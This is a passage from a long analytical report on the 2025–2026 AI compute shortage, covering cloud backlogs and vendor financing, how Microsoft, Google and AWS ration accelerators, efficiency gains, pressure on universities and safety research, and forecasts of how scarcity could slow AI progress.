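In October 2025, Microsoft's backlog was $392 billion. When an analyst asked how concentrated it was, Hood said it covered "numerous products" and customers of all sizes, Millward reported. OpenAI had just agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A few months later, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog.

OpenAI still accounted for a large share of the backlog in June 2026, at least 32%. The whole backlog had grown 84% in a year, from about $368 billion to $678 billion. If none of the earlier amount came from OpenAI, growth of 25% would have brought the non-OpenAI part to $461 billion, leaving $217 billion for OpenAI. If some of the earlier amount did, OpenAI's share would be larger. Oracle depends on OpenAI even more, because OpenAI's contract for a reported $300 billion made up more than half of Oracle's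 backlog in late 2025.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI can pay. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments to all suppliers at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. But on the October 2026 call, Gabriela Borges, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, said OpenAI accounted for 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter, or about $10 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would work through the $217 billion backlog in five to six years, so it would not need to pay Microsoft much more each year than it does now. However, some of the $10 billion may be payments that don't count towards the backlog.

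Anthropic's commitment of at least $44.9 billion gives Microsoft a second large AI developer as a customer. This protects Microsoft if OpenAI loses business to Anthropic, but not if investors stop funding both. However, Microsoft said all the growth in its backlog between March and June 2026 came from customers other than the leading model developers.

Several suppliers also own part of their largest customers. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to spend $30 billion on Azure. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which expanded its AWS contract by $100 billion.

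Suppose a provider invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the provider's cloud. The provider reports $5 billion of revenue, but none of that money came from outside the two companies. If other investors then value the developer more highly, partly because it has secured so much computing capacity, the provider also reports a gain on its shares. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic between April and June 2026. Amazon recorded one of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That gain is the main reason Amazon's profit was slightly lower a year later, even though its operations earned much more.

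If the developer fails, the provider loses its investment and future revenue at the same time, and is left with idle machines. Lenders who saw the contract as proof of demand may also become more cautious.

These investments are defensible. A developer with too little cash to pay in advance can pay partly in shares, and a provider that knows its customer well may judge the risk well. The provider can also rent the machines to someone else if demand from other customers is strong. Anyone assessing demand should still ask how much of a customer's spending comes from its own sales, and subtract what its suppliers have invested.

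### Who can stop the spending

Shareholders have little direct control over data centre spending. They elect the directors, who approve budgets and large commitments, but shareholders don't vote on individual data centres. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes through shares that carry extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half of the votes at Alphabet. Other investors in these two companies can sell their shares or sue, but they can't outvote the founders. Larry Ellison has great influence at Oracle but not a majority, since he owns about 40% of the company.

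Microsoft and Amazon have no such controlling owner, so their boards could in principle resist a chief executive more easily. The known disputes at Microsoft, however, have been among its executives. Hood's doubts led to the pause in construction in 2025, and executives debated neocloud contracts in autumn 2026.

Lenders have more direct power over companies that need their money. A lender can set conditions, such as a minimum cash balance, and can refuse to fund the next project. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Oracle said its development partner had chosen a different investor and the project was on schedule. A single lender's refusal may therefore change only who funds a project and at what price.

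Credit ratings affect the price of borrowing. In 2025 S&P and Moody's both rated Oracle two steps above junk and warned that they might lower the rating. Many funds can't hold junk bonds, so a two-step downgrade would force some of them to sell Oracle's. Microsoft has the highest possible rating and can borrow much more before lenders start to worry.

Bondholders sued Oracle in January 2026, alleging that it had sold them $18 billion of bonds without revealing how much more it would soon need to borrow. Like the CoreWeave suit, this one followed investors' losses. Lawsuits may improve what companies disclose, but they come too late to change how much a company builds.

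Companies with strong cash flow and a controlling founder, such as Alphabet and Meta, have the most freedom to make a mistake. But needing outside money reduces that freedom, because new lenders and shareholders can refuse to provide it.

### Whether money has become the limit

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. IREN fell 9%, Nebius 11% and CoreWeave 7% in early trading on 5 November after reports about Microsoft's delayed spending (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay*).

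A fall in share prices limits capacity only if it leaves companies unable to pay for chips, power and buildings they could otherwise get. Those companies would then be cancelling projects, and companies with plenty of cash would find these inputs easier to buy. If physical supply were still the constraint, cash-rich companies would have money they couldn't spend because the inputs weren't available.

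Microsoft spent less than it planned because capacity came late, and it still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow that quarter. The deliveries were late between July and September, before most of the fall in share prices, so the fall can't have caused those delays. In some cases, news of the delays pushed neocloud shares down.

Reuters reported that investors were worried about the financing of AI, the returns on it and the possibility that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. If new rules did slow construction, the limit would again be sites and permits. Lower share prices can therefore reflect expected shortages of physical inputs as well as doubts about financing and returns.

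Amazon is closer to a financial limit. Without borrowing, selling shares or using its savings, it would have to cut its spending by about a fifth to match its cash flow. However, lenders had shown no sign of turning it away. Amazon also expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which should raise its cash flow if the forecast is right.

The evidence of a financial limit is strongest for neoclouds. *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026), an article on the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch, reports that investors were selling neocloud shares despite strong demand for GPUs, because the companies were relying on debt to grow. It cites a forecast that more than 80% of them will struggle to stay independent. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* is about how many such companies the market and Nvidia can support.

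Higher interest rates can quickly use up a neocloud's profit. If IREN had borrowed the full $5.8 billion for Microsoft's equipment, a rise in its interest rate from 7% to 10% would add $174 million a year to its interest costs, or 9% of the contract's annual revenue. Microsoft pays a fixed price, so IREN would bear the increase. Raising money by selling shares also becomes more expensive when the share price falls. A neocloud worth $10 billion has to sell new shares worth 10% of its value to raise $1 billion, but if its value halves, it has to sell shares worth 20%.

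A neocloud's financing problem can look to Microsoft like a physical shortage. If a neocloud delays ordering generators because a loan has become too expensive, its building opens late and Microsoft reports a late delivery. This may have happened with IREN. Loan costs were the cause in one account and missing equipment in another, and both can be true. The evidence on the other late projects points to permits in New Jersey and the grid in Essex.

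As of early December 2026, finance had probably become the limit for some neoclouds but not for the large providers. Oracle is the hardest to classify, because it has a full order book but the weakest finances of the five. Microsoft could help some of its suppliers by paying more in advance, as it did with the 20% prepayment in its IREN contract. That would speed up a project that lacks only money, but Microsoft could lose more cash if the supplier failed before finishing the building.

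## Dividing capacity that falls short of demand

In a shortage, each provider has to decide how to divide its accelerators among ordinary customers, large AI developers, its own products and its researchers.

An ordinary customer pays rent immediately. A developer commits to spending far more, but there is a greater risk that it can't pay. A product such as Copilot brings in subscriptions and helps keep customers on Microsoft's other software. Research earns nothing at first. At the market rent used earlier, $2.40 an hour per accelerator, a provider that lends 10,000 accelerators to its researchers for a month could have earned $17.5 million by renting them to customers. If nobody else wanted the machines, the same research would cost little more than the electricity. A shortage therefore raises the real cost of research even when the research budget stays the same.

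### Microsoft's own products come first

In October 2025 an analyst asked Amy Hood how much revenue Microsoft was losing because Azure was short of capacity. According to Microsoft (2025), Hood gave no figure but said Azure's growth could have been higher. She said Azure probably bore most of the loss because Microsoft first gave capacity to its own products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, security tools and GitHub, and to its research and product engineering teams.

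Hood was more specific on a call in January 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). She said Microsoft allocated capacity first to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and product development, and Azure got "the remainder". Azure's reported growth was 39%, but she said it would have been "over 40" per cent if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online between July and December 2025.

That estimate is only a minimum, since "over 40" could mean 41 or 50. Azure earned just over $100 billion in the year to June 2026, 41% more than the year before, so one percentage point of growth is worth roughly $180 million a quarter. Azure lost at least that much. Microsoft as a whole lost less than Azure did, because it earned money from the GPUs through Copilot instead.

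Large developers aren't in Hood's order of priority, but their contracts protect them. She said on the same call that most of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract to customers for most of their useful life. A small Azure customer without a contract therefore gets what is left after Copilot, research and the deliveries Microsoft owes to companies such as OpenAI. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how much that is. Directions on Microsoft noted that the company gave no new figure in July 2026 for the split between its own services and its biggest Azure customers.

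The business that receives capacity last also absorbs any difference between planned and actual supply. Suppose Microsoft expects 100 units of new capacity and plans 30 for Copilot, 20 for research and 50 for Azure. If 10 units arrive late and Copilot and research still get their full allocations, Azure gets 40, so a 10% shortfall for the company becomes a 20% shortfall for Azure. Ten extra units would raise Azure's supply by 20%. This is one reason Azure's growth is so sensitive to when a building opens.

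Nadella defended the order in January by saying that Microsoft did not want to maximise just one of its businesses. A Copilot subscriber may stay for many years, so serving one can be worth more than renting out the same chip for a quarter. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, by St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), suggests a stricter test, giving scarce hardware to the use that earns the most per dollar of equipment. Copilot might pass that test, but Microsoft hasn't published the figures that would show whether it does.

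### Google's researchers and Amazon's engineers

Sundar Pichai said in July 2026 that Google's first priority in allocating TPUs was what it needed to compete in developing artificial general intelligence (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). After that, Google uses its chips mainly to serve its own models to consumers and, through Google Cloud, to businesses. It increasingly steers customers who want the chips themselves towards TPUs in their own or other companies' data centres. Businesses that use Gemini, Google's family of models, therefore benefit from this order, while those that want to run their own models on Google's machines have low priority.

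Pichai repeated the order in a podcast interview in October. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that he described the policy as "forgoing short-term revenues". He did not say how much revenue, how many customers the policy affected or what share of the machines went to Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division. According to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Google has rented capacity from companies such as SpaceX, at a high short-term cost, to help some large customers in the meantime.

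The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes this. In August, according to *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026), it argued that Google Cloud had won a fight with the Gemini team over computing. Its main evidence was the departure of several senior researchers. Cloud's revenue had also grown 82% in a year, which is hard to reconcile with a business that gets only leftover capacity. But Cloud's capacity could still grow quickly even if DeepMind has first claim. If DeepMind takes 30 units out of 100 before anyone else, and the total then doubles while DeepMind's needs rise to 50, the capacity left for everyone else more than doubles, from 70 to 150. Decrypt reported in October that Google credited the strong results of a Gemini 4 model partly to extra computing, so DeepMind evidently wasn't badly short of it.

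Google has had to ration computing for years. In 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, partly because it lacked the computing for two separate frontier projects, as Demis Hassabis, who led the merged group, explained in Fortune (2026). Since 2025 a committee of senior managers has divided computing between Cloud, DeepMind and the consumer products, according to 董's *Agentic AI新趋势*, which recounts reporting by The Information. A laboratory that has priority within the company must still divide its share among its own researchers. Noam Shazeer, one of Google's best-known AI researchers, left in the summer of 2026 because he was unhappy with his access to computing.

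Amazon has published no comparable order, but its handling of CPUs suggests that it puts paying customers before its own engineers. 董 reports that in May 2026 AWS executives told engineers to save computing capacity wherever they could to meet future customer demand. Teams had deadlines for cutting their use and were shutting down idle servers to free them for customers. One engineer said that getting CPU servers now took days rather than hours. AWS said it was still meeting the vast majority of internal and customer demand.

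### Who loses under each kind of rationing

A provider that has chosen its priorities still has to turn people away somehow. Most use several methods at once.

| Method | How it works | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Capacity goes to those who will pay more | Users with fixed budgets, such as universities |
| Long commitments | Customers who sign for years get machines first | Firms that can't predict their needs or raise the money |
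| Waiting lists | Customers wait their turn | Newcomers and anyone with a deadline |
| Usage limits | Each account may use only so much | Heavy users and new accounts |
| Closed regions | The provider stops taking new subscriptions in one place | New customers who need that place |
| Weaker default models | A smaller model answers unless the user chooses or pays for a larger one | People with hard tasks, who may not notice |

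AWS has used price to divide scarce capacity. In January 2026 it raised the price of Capacity Blocks, which are advance bookings of accelerators, by about 15%, according to InfoQ's *AWS Hikes EC2 Capacity Block Rates by 15%* (2026). The increase covered both older and newer Nvidia machines. A laboratory with a fixed grant can now book about 13% fewer hours, while a company that passes the increase on to its customers may not cut its use at all.

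Long commitments can exclude a small firm even when the hourly price is reasonable. Suppose a start-up needs 64 accelerators for three months. At $2.40 an hour each, that costs about $340,000. If the provider will sell only a two-year term, the bill is about $2.7 million, and the firm has to find another use for the machines after three months or leave them idle. In *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026), Aran Khanna of Archera, which insures cloud customers against such commitments, says AI is forcing customers into multiyear terms. Archera gains if customers fear being locked in, but his account is consistent with AWS having sold most of its large blocks of capacity through 2027.

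A waiting list is less fair than it looks, because it favours whoever asked first over whoever needs the machines most. It also encourages customers to join before they are sure they need the capacity, as project developers do in the queues for grid connections.

New customers of the big clouds often start with a quota of zero for the most powerful accelerators and must apply for more, according to GMI Cloud, which says the review can take hours or days. GMI competes with those clouds, so it has reason to stress the inconvenience. Limits also apply to finished products. In March 2025 OpenAI restricted image generation in ChatGPT after a surge of requests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that its GPUs were melting.

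A limit that counts requests can be very unfair, because two people who send the same number can use very different amounts of computing. In the Microsoft data that St. Amant and colleagues studied, a long request cost about 26 times as much to serve as a short one. Charging by use addresses this problem, and in July 2026 Microsoft added usage-based charging to Cowork, the part of Copilot that carries out tasks with several steps.

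Microsoft has also limited new subscriptions in parts of the United States and Europe to protect existing customers. 李 says these limits sent some business to competitors. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the US restrictions covered Northern Virginia and Texas and applied to ordinary servers as well as AI machines. A new customer can often use another region, but a hospital or bank that must keep its data in one country may not have that choice. Microsoft hasn't said how many customers it turned away.

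Weaker default models are the hardest kind of rationing to see from outside. On the July 2026 call, Microsoft said that in Excel its small MAI-Code-1-Flash model matched the quality of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, at a much lower cost. If so, most users lose nothing, but the claim doesn't cover uncommon tasks, and a user who gets a poor answer may not know that a better model was available. The lower cost would justify switching models even without a shortage, so it is unclear how much of the switch is rationing.

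### Why on-demand customers still get errors

AWS keeps some capacity back for Bedrock, its service for using AI models, and for on-demand customers, who pay by the hour or second without reserving anything, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). It does this because if it sold every machine on a long contract, a shop couldn't add servers for a holiday sale and a new company couldn't start. Practitioners discussing this in November said they still had trouble getting ordinary on-demand servers, and reported similar problems at other providers.

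Both accounts can be true. AWS has to hold its reserve as particular types of machine in particular places, so spare servers in Ohio don't help someone who needs a GPU in Frankfurt. *g6e.2xlarge InsufficientInstanceCapacity in eu-central-1*, a post on AWS's help forum, describes a user's repeated errors when starting a single GPU server in Frankfurt. According to the post, the user switched the server on only when there was work for it, which is how on-demand computing is meant to be used.

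Such errors encourage customers to hoard GPUs. HKU SPACE's *Secure short-term GPU capacity for ML workloads* explains that some customers keep GPUs running when they don't need them, because they may be unable to get them back after stopping them. If ten customers each need one GPU for six hours a day, with their use spread across the day, three GPUs could serve them all. If each customer holds a GPU all day, they need ten, which worsens the shortage without any more work being done.

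Customers can guard against a shortage by reserving capacity in advance. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML* describes reservations that last up to six months, which suit a planned training run better than a service whose traffic changes from hour to hour. A customer that depends on such a service should probably reserve enough capacity for its minimum load, test a second type of machine and prepare to run in a second region.

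AWS publishes neither the size of its reserve nor the share of requests that fail. Complaints on forums show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people don't post when a server starts normally. A consultant who helps companies use AWS told The Information that he had seen no shortages of CPU capacity that customers had secured by contract, so the risk seems to fall mainly on customers without such contracts.

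### Getting more work from the same machines

Software improvements can increase capacity within weeks, without new buildings or power lines. The biggest gains in inference often come from batching, which means serving many requests at once. A model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the accelerator reads the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory. If each read takes 20 milliseconds, a single user gets 50 tokens a second. The accelerator can use the same read to serve 32 users together, producing up to 1,600 tokens a second in total.

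Memory limits batch size because the accelerator also has to store working data for every request in progress. A few very long requests can fill the memory and hold up dozens of short ones. St. Amant and colleagues therefore sorted requests by length and sent each group to its own machines. During one peak hour in one region, the machines serving the shortest requests ran batches 14 times as large as those serving the longest. Serving all the requests took about half as many GPUs as before.

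In the same data, long requests made up less than 9% of the traffic but used more than 60% of the GPUs. A 10% rise in traffic would require the fleet to grow by less than 3% if all the new requests were short, but by 72% if they were all long. A forecast based on the average request could therefore be far too low or far too high. These figures come from a single workload, and splitting machines into too many groups can leave some of them idle, so other providers may gain less than half.

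Smaller models need less computing because there are fewer weights to read. Microsoft says switching to its own voice model cut GPU costs in Dynamics 365, its business software, by 89%, enough to serve about nine times as many requests for the same money. Lower precision also helps, by storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, leaving less to read and more memory for requests. The rounding can make answers worse, so engineers have to test each model before they rely on it.

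Better scheduling lets a provider use capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The provider can run training jobs at night on machines that serve users by day, or move small jobs onto one server to free another. *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (Stevens, 2026) reports a claim by Gilad Elyashar of ScaleOps that customers leave much of the capacity they pay for idle despite the shortage. ScaleOps sells software for better scheduling, so he has an interest in saying this, but Amazon's search for idle servers among its own teams suggests he is at least partly right.

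Microsoft's fourfold gain in Copilot's throughput in the first half of 2026 shows how much capacity software can free and how quickly new demand can use it up. If Copilot ran on 100,000 accelerators in January, for example, 25,000 could do the same work after the gain. At the earlier figures of 2 kilowatts per accelerator and a ratio of 1.25, the 75,000 freed accelerators need about 190 megawatts, as much as six of the data centres Microsoft opened in the second quarter.

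But Copilot's workload grew. Paid seats doubled in about six months, from 15 million to more than 30 million. Conversations per user nearly doubled over a year, so they may have risen by about 40% in half a year. Together these changes multiply the work by 2.8, so Copilot needs 70,000 accelerators instead of 25,000, which still frees 30,000. If each conversation also needs 43% more computing, the saving disappears. That is quite possible, because an agent working through a many-step task uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question.

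Without the efficiency gain, the extra work would have needed 280,000 accelerators, and Microsoft would have had to take them from Azure or turn users away. Planners should count efficiency gains as new supply but shouldn't assume they will free up machines.

### Small firms, universities and safety research

One advantage small firms have in a shortage is that they need little capacity. A company looking for eight GPUs can use spare capacity that is too small for a developer looking for 100,000. Many small firms also don't need to rent accelerators at all, because they can pay for a model by the token through a service such as Bedrock. The small firms that train or run their own models probably suffer most, since they face the price rises, quotas and long contract terms without much bargaining power.

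Universities were short of computing power before 2026. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in 2024, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower. Only about a tenth could use Nvidia's H100, then one of the best accelerators available. The survey is small and too old to show the effects of the present shortage. Academics who can tolerate interruptions have often used spot servers, which are spare machines that AWS sells at up to 90% off and can take back at two minutes' notice. 董 reports that these have become harder to get in large numbers, so academics may be losing their cheapest option first. Public computing programmes replace some of the lost capacity.

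Safety research, which includes testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour and finding ways to make them do what people intend, competes for the same machines. The best-documented case is at OpenAI, which set up a team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

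Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs and had never given it anything close to 20%. The two accounts agree, though Leike had fallen out with the company's leaders over its priorities and Fortune's sources were anonymous. OpenAI published no record of the team's compute use that would confirm or refute them.

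The promise also covered only 20% of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not increase as OpenAI secured more. If OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total.

The shortage doesn't fully explain what happened, because OpenAI had accelerators and chose to use them for other things. Scarcity did make the promise harder to keep, since every GPU the team used was one that ChatGPT's users or another research group also wanted. The same pressure probably exists elsewhere. DeepMind has first claim on Google's machines, for instance, but that doesn't guarantee its safety researchers any capacity.

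Researchers outside the large companies can rent accelerators to study models whose weights are public, or pay by the token to test closed models. Tests of AI agents often involve long tasks, which are the most expensive kind to serve, so higher prices and usage limits could restrict these tests more than they restrict ordinary use. Nobody seems to publish regular figures on how much computing the large companies give to safety research, or on how many outside projects have shrunk or stopped for lack of it, so the amount of safety work the shortage has prevented is unknown.

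An official who wants a company to reserve computing for safety research should ask it to commit to a number of accelerator-hours each quarter, disclose its total for that quarter, and publish what the researchers received. OpenAI's promise gave a percentage and a period, but no total that outsiders could check.

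## How much the shortage slows AI

A shortage of computing capacity could slow the training of the strongest models, the running of finished models for users, or the spread of AI through the economy, but not necessarily all three. In spring 2026 Anthropic was still able to get capacity, agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre built by its rival xAI, while other customers paid more for the remaining supply. The price of an hour of GPU time had risen by about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much.

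### How a developer outgrows the world's supply

Epoch AI, a research group, measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later, or about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI computing grew more slowly, tripling in 2025.

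Suppose the world has 100 units of computing and one developer uses 10. If the developer quadruples its use to 40 while the world's total triples to 300, everyone else goes from 90 units to 260. Their supply still grows 2.9-fold, so the developer's gain barely affects it. But if their demand has quadrupled to 360, they are 100 units short while the developer has all it wanted.

A developer can outgrow the world's supply of AI computing only while its share is small. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the sum of its central estimates. Between 12 and 16 million were probably running worldwide, so the five had roughly 40–50% of the total. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing between them and grow a third faster than the total. They would use about 80% within five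 years, and after that they could grow little faster than the chip industry.

The largest training run is one of the last things a shortage would stop, because a developer can also shift computing to it from other work. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving users. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, and the rest went to experiments. If that 10% still held in 2025, final runs used about 5% of OpenAI's computing, and the company could have doubled that share by taking about a twentieth of the computing used for everything else. Epoch AI found that final runs also used a minority of research computing at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

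### Whether training can keep growing until 2030

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) concluded that limits on power and chips were unlikely to stop training from growing at its current rate before 2030 if investment continued.

The report projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4–16 gigawatts of power, and that the United States can probably support runs of about 10. Newer data fit this fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI data centres were approaching one gigawatt in November 2026, and the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. From one gigawatt at the end of 2026, that capacity would have to double every 12 months to reach 16 gigawatts by the end of 2030, but only every 24 months to reach 4. Developers can also split a run across several sites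 and build where power is available soonest.

The margin on chips is thinner. Bengio and colleagues say that, if existing growth continues, the largest training run of 2030 would be about 10,000 times the size of the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and that chip production could support a run 100,000 times the size. They cite an estimate that a single company holds between 10% and 40% of the world's data centre AI chips. But a tenfold margin does not last long at recent growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, training runs growing at that rate would reach 10,000 times GPT-4's size at the end of 2028 and 100,000 times in spring 2030.

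Chip supply is growing more slowly than that. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

Part of the difference comes from longer training. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, the point at which longer runs stop making economic sense. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else made up for it, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. To maintain fivefold growth, the largest run would have to double its share of the world's chips every year. If the largest run used 2% of them one year, the largest run five years later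 would need 64%.

The schedule for the largest sites also suggests some slowing. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the record would double about every 11 months. Larger sites may still appear, since Epoch AI finds that developers can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. However, that estimate is based on projects that had secured power, so it is a poor guide for developers still waiting for it.

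The report's finding looks sound until about 2028 and less certain after that. It also depends on investment, since the next generation of training runs may cost $1–10 billion each in computing alone. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The evidence on what developers have actually trained is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so growth could already have slowed without outsiders knowing.

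### What slower growth would cost

The time needed to reach a given amount of computing depends on how often it doubles:

months needed = number of doublings × months per doubling

A hundredfold rise in computing takes about 6.6 doublings. That is about 66 months if computing doubles every ten months, and about 100 months, nearly three years longer, if it doubles every 15 months. A tenfold rise takes half as many doublings, so the same slowdown delays it by only about 17 months.

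If all of a developer's new capacity arrives six months late but then grows as fast as before, the developer stays six months behind. The delay gets longer only if growth slows. Most of the reported problems, such as a missing transformer or a late permit, delay particular projects. They slow the long-run trend only if they keep affecting a rising share of new capacity.

Estimating AI capability from computing power requires a further model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

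They assume that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need computing. Ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so steady progress needs ever more experiments. In the long run, progress is then proportional to the growth of computing:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

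If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. The researchers applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the wait falls in the slow period.

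As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family uses the same algorithms, so only the computing changes. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model was trained. This supports the link between computing and capability, but does not test the more contentious assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as experiments allow.

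Recent progress fits the model less well. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Estimated growth in training compute stayed at fivefold throughout. Reasoning therefore seems to have more than doubled the pace of progress, although reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer.

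*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, models a weaker link between compute and progress. It assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace, and a developer with 25% less would progress 13% more slowly. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue, whereas in the model of Whitfill and colleagues it would eventually fade out. Because the square root is an assumption, the paper is useful for showing how much the results depend on the exponent, but it does not establish the exponent's true value.

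### Whether better algorithms can replace computing

Researchers could respond to a shortage by designing experiments more carefully, with AI systems doing much of the thinking, and by testing ideas on small models. Sceptics reply that an idea for a large model eventually needs a test at large scale, however much thought goes into it first.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimate, called the elasticity of substitution, is based on how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A value above 1 means that research labour can largely replace computing, and a value of 0 means that it can't replace any.

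Their first model counts raw compute and gives 2.58. Their second counts the number of experiments a developer can run near the size of its best model, and gives −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The number of such experiments can fall even while compute grows. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of research compute and a large experiment takes 100, so it can run ten. A year later it has 3,000 units, but its models have grown and each experiment takes 500, so it can run only six.

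The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and the researchers had to assume that every developer always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Getting that ratio wrong would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but could badly distort the second estimate if it changed.

Other evidence suggests that algorithms need scale. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that two of the biggest advances in language models helped large models much more than small ones. These were the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and a better balance between model size and training data. A developer short of computing power would gain less from such methods and might never discover them. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large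 models because their computing power kept growing. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different methods.

The table uses an example to show how much this dispute matters. It assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and that algorithms triple in efficiency each year, a common estimate. A shortage then cuts growth in training compute to 2.5-fold a year.

| Case | Training compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Combined, per year | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
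|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.6 years |
| Only computing slows | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 3.4 years |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 2.5× | 1.9× | 4.7× | 4.5 years |

The shortage delays AI by about ten months if progress in algorithms is unaffected, and by nearly two years if that progress depends on computing power. To cancel the slowdown, algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year, the top of the two- to sixfold range that Bengio and colleagues give for past progress.

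AI could speed up research enough to sustain progress without more computing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without any extra staff or computing if each additional point on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the recent figure at about 9%, because Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity while the index rose 16 points. They think the staff overestimated the gain but that the effect is growing. On those numbers, AI research still needed more computing in September 2026 to keep up its pace, though perhaps not for much longer.

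Bengio and colleagues consider four outcomes plausible for 2030, from a halt in progress to AI that matches or exceeds people at cognitive work. Limited computing power is one possible cause of the two slowest outcomes, and others include falling investment and weaker returns from current methods.

### What users have had to wait for

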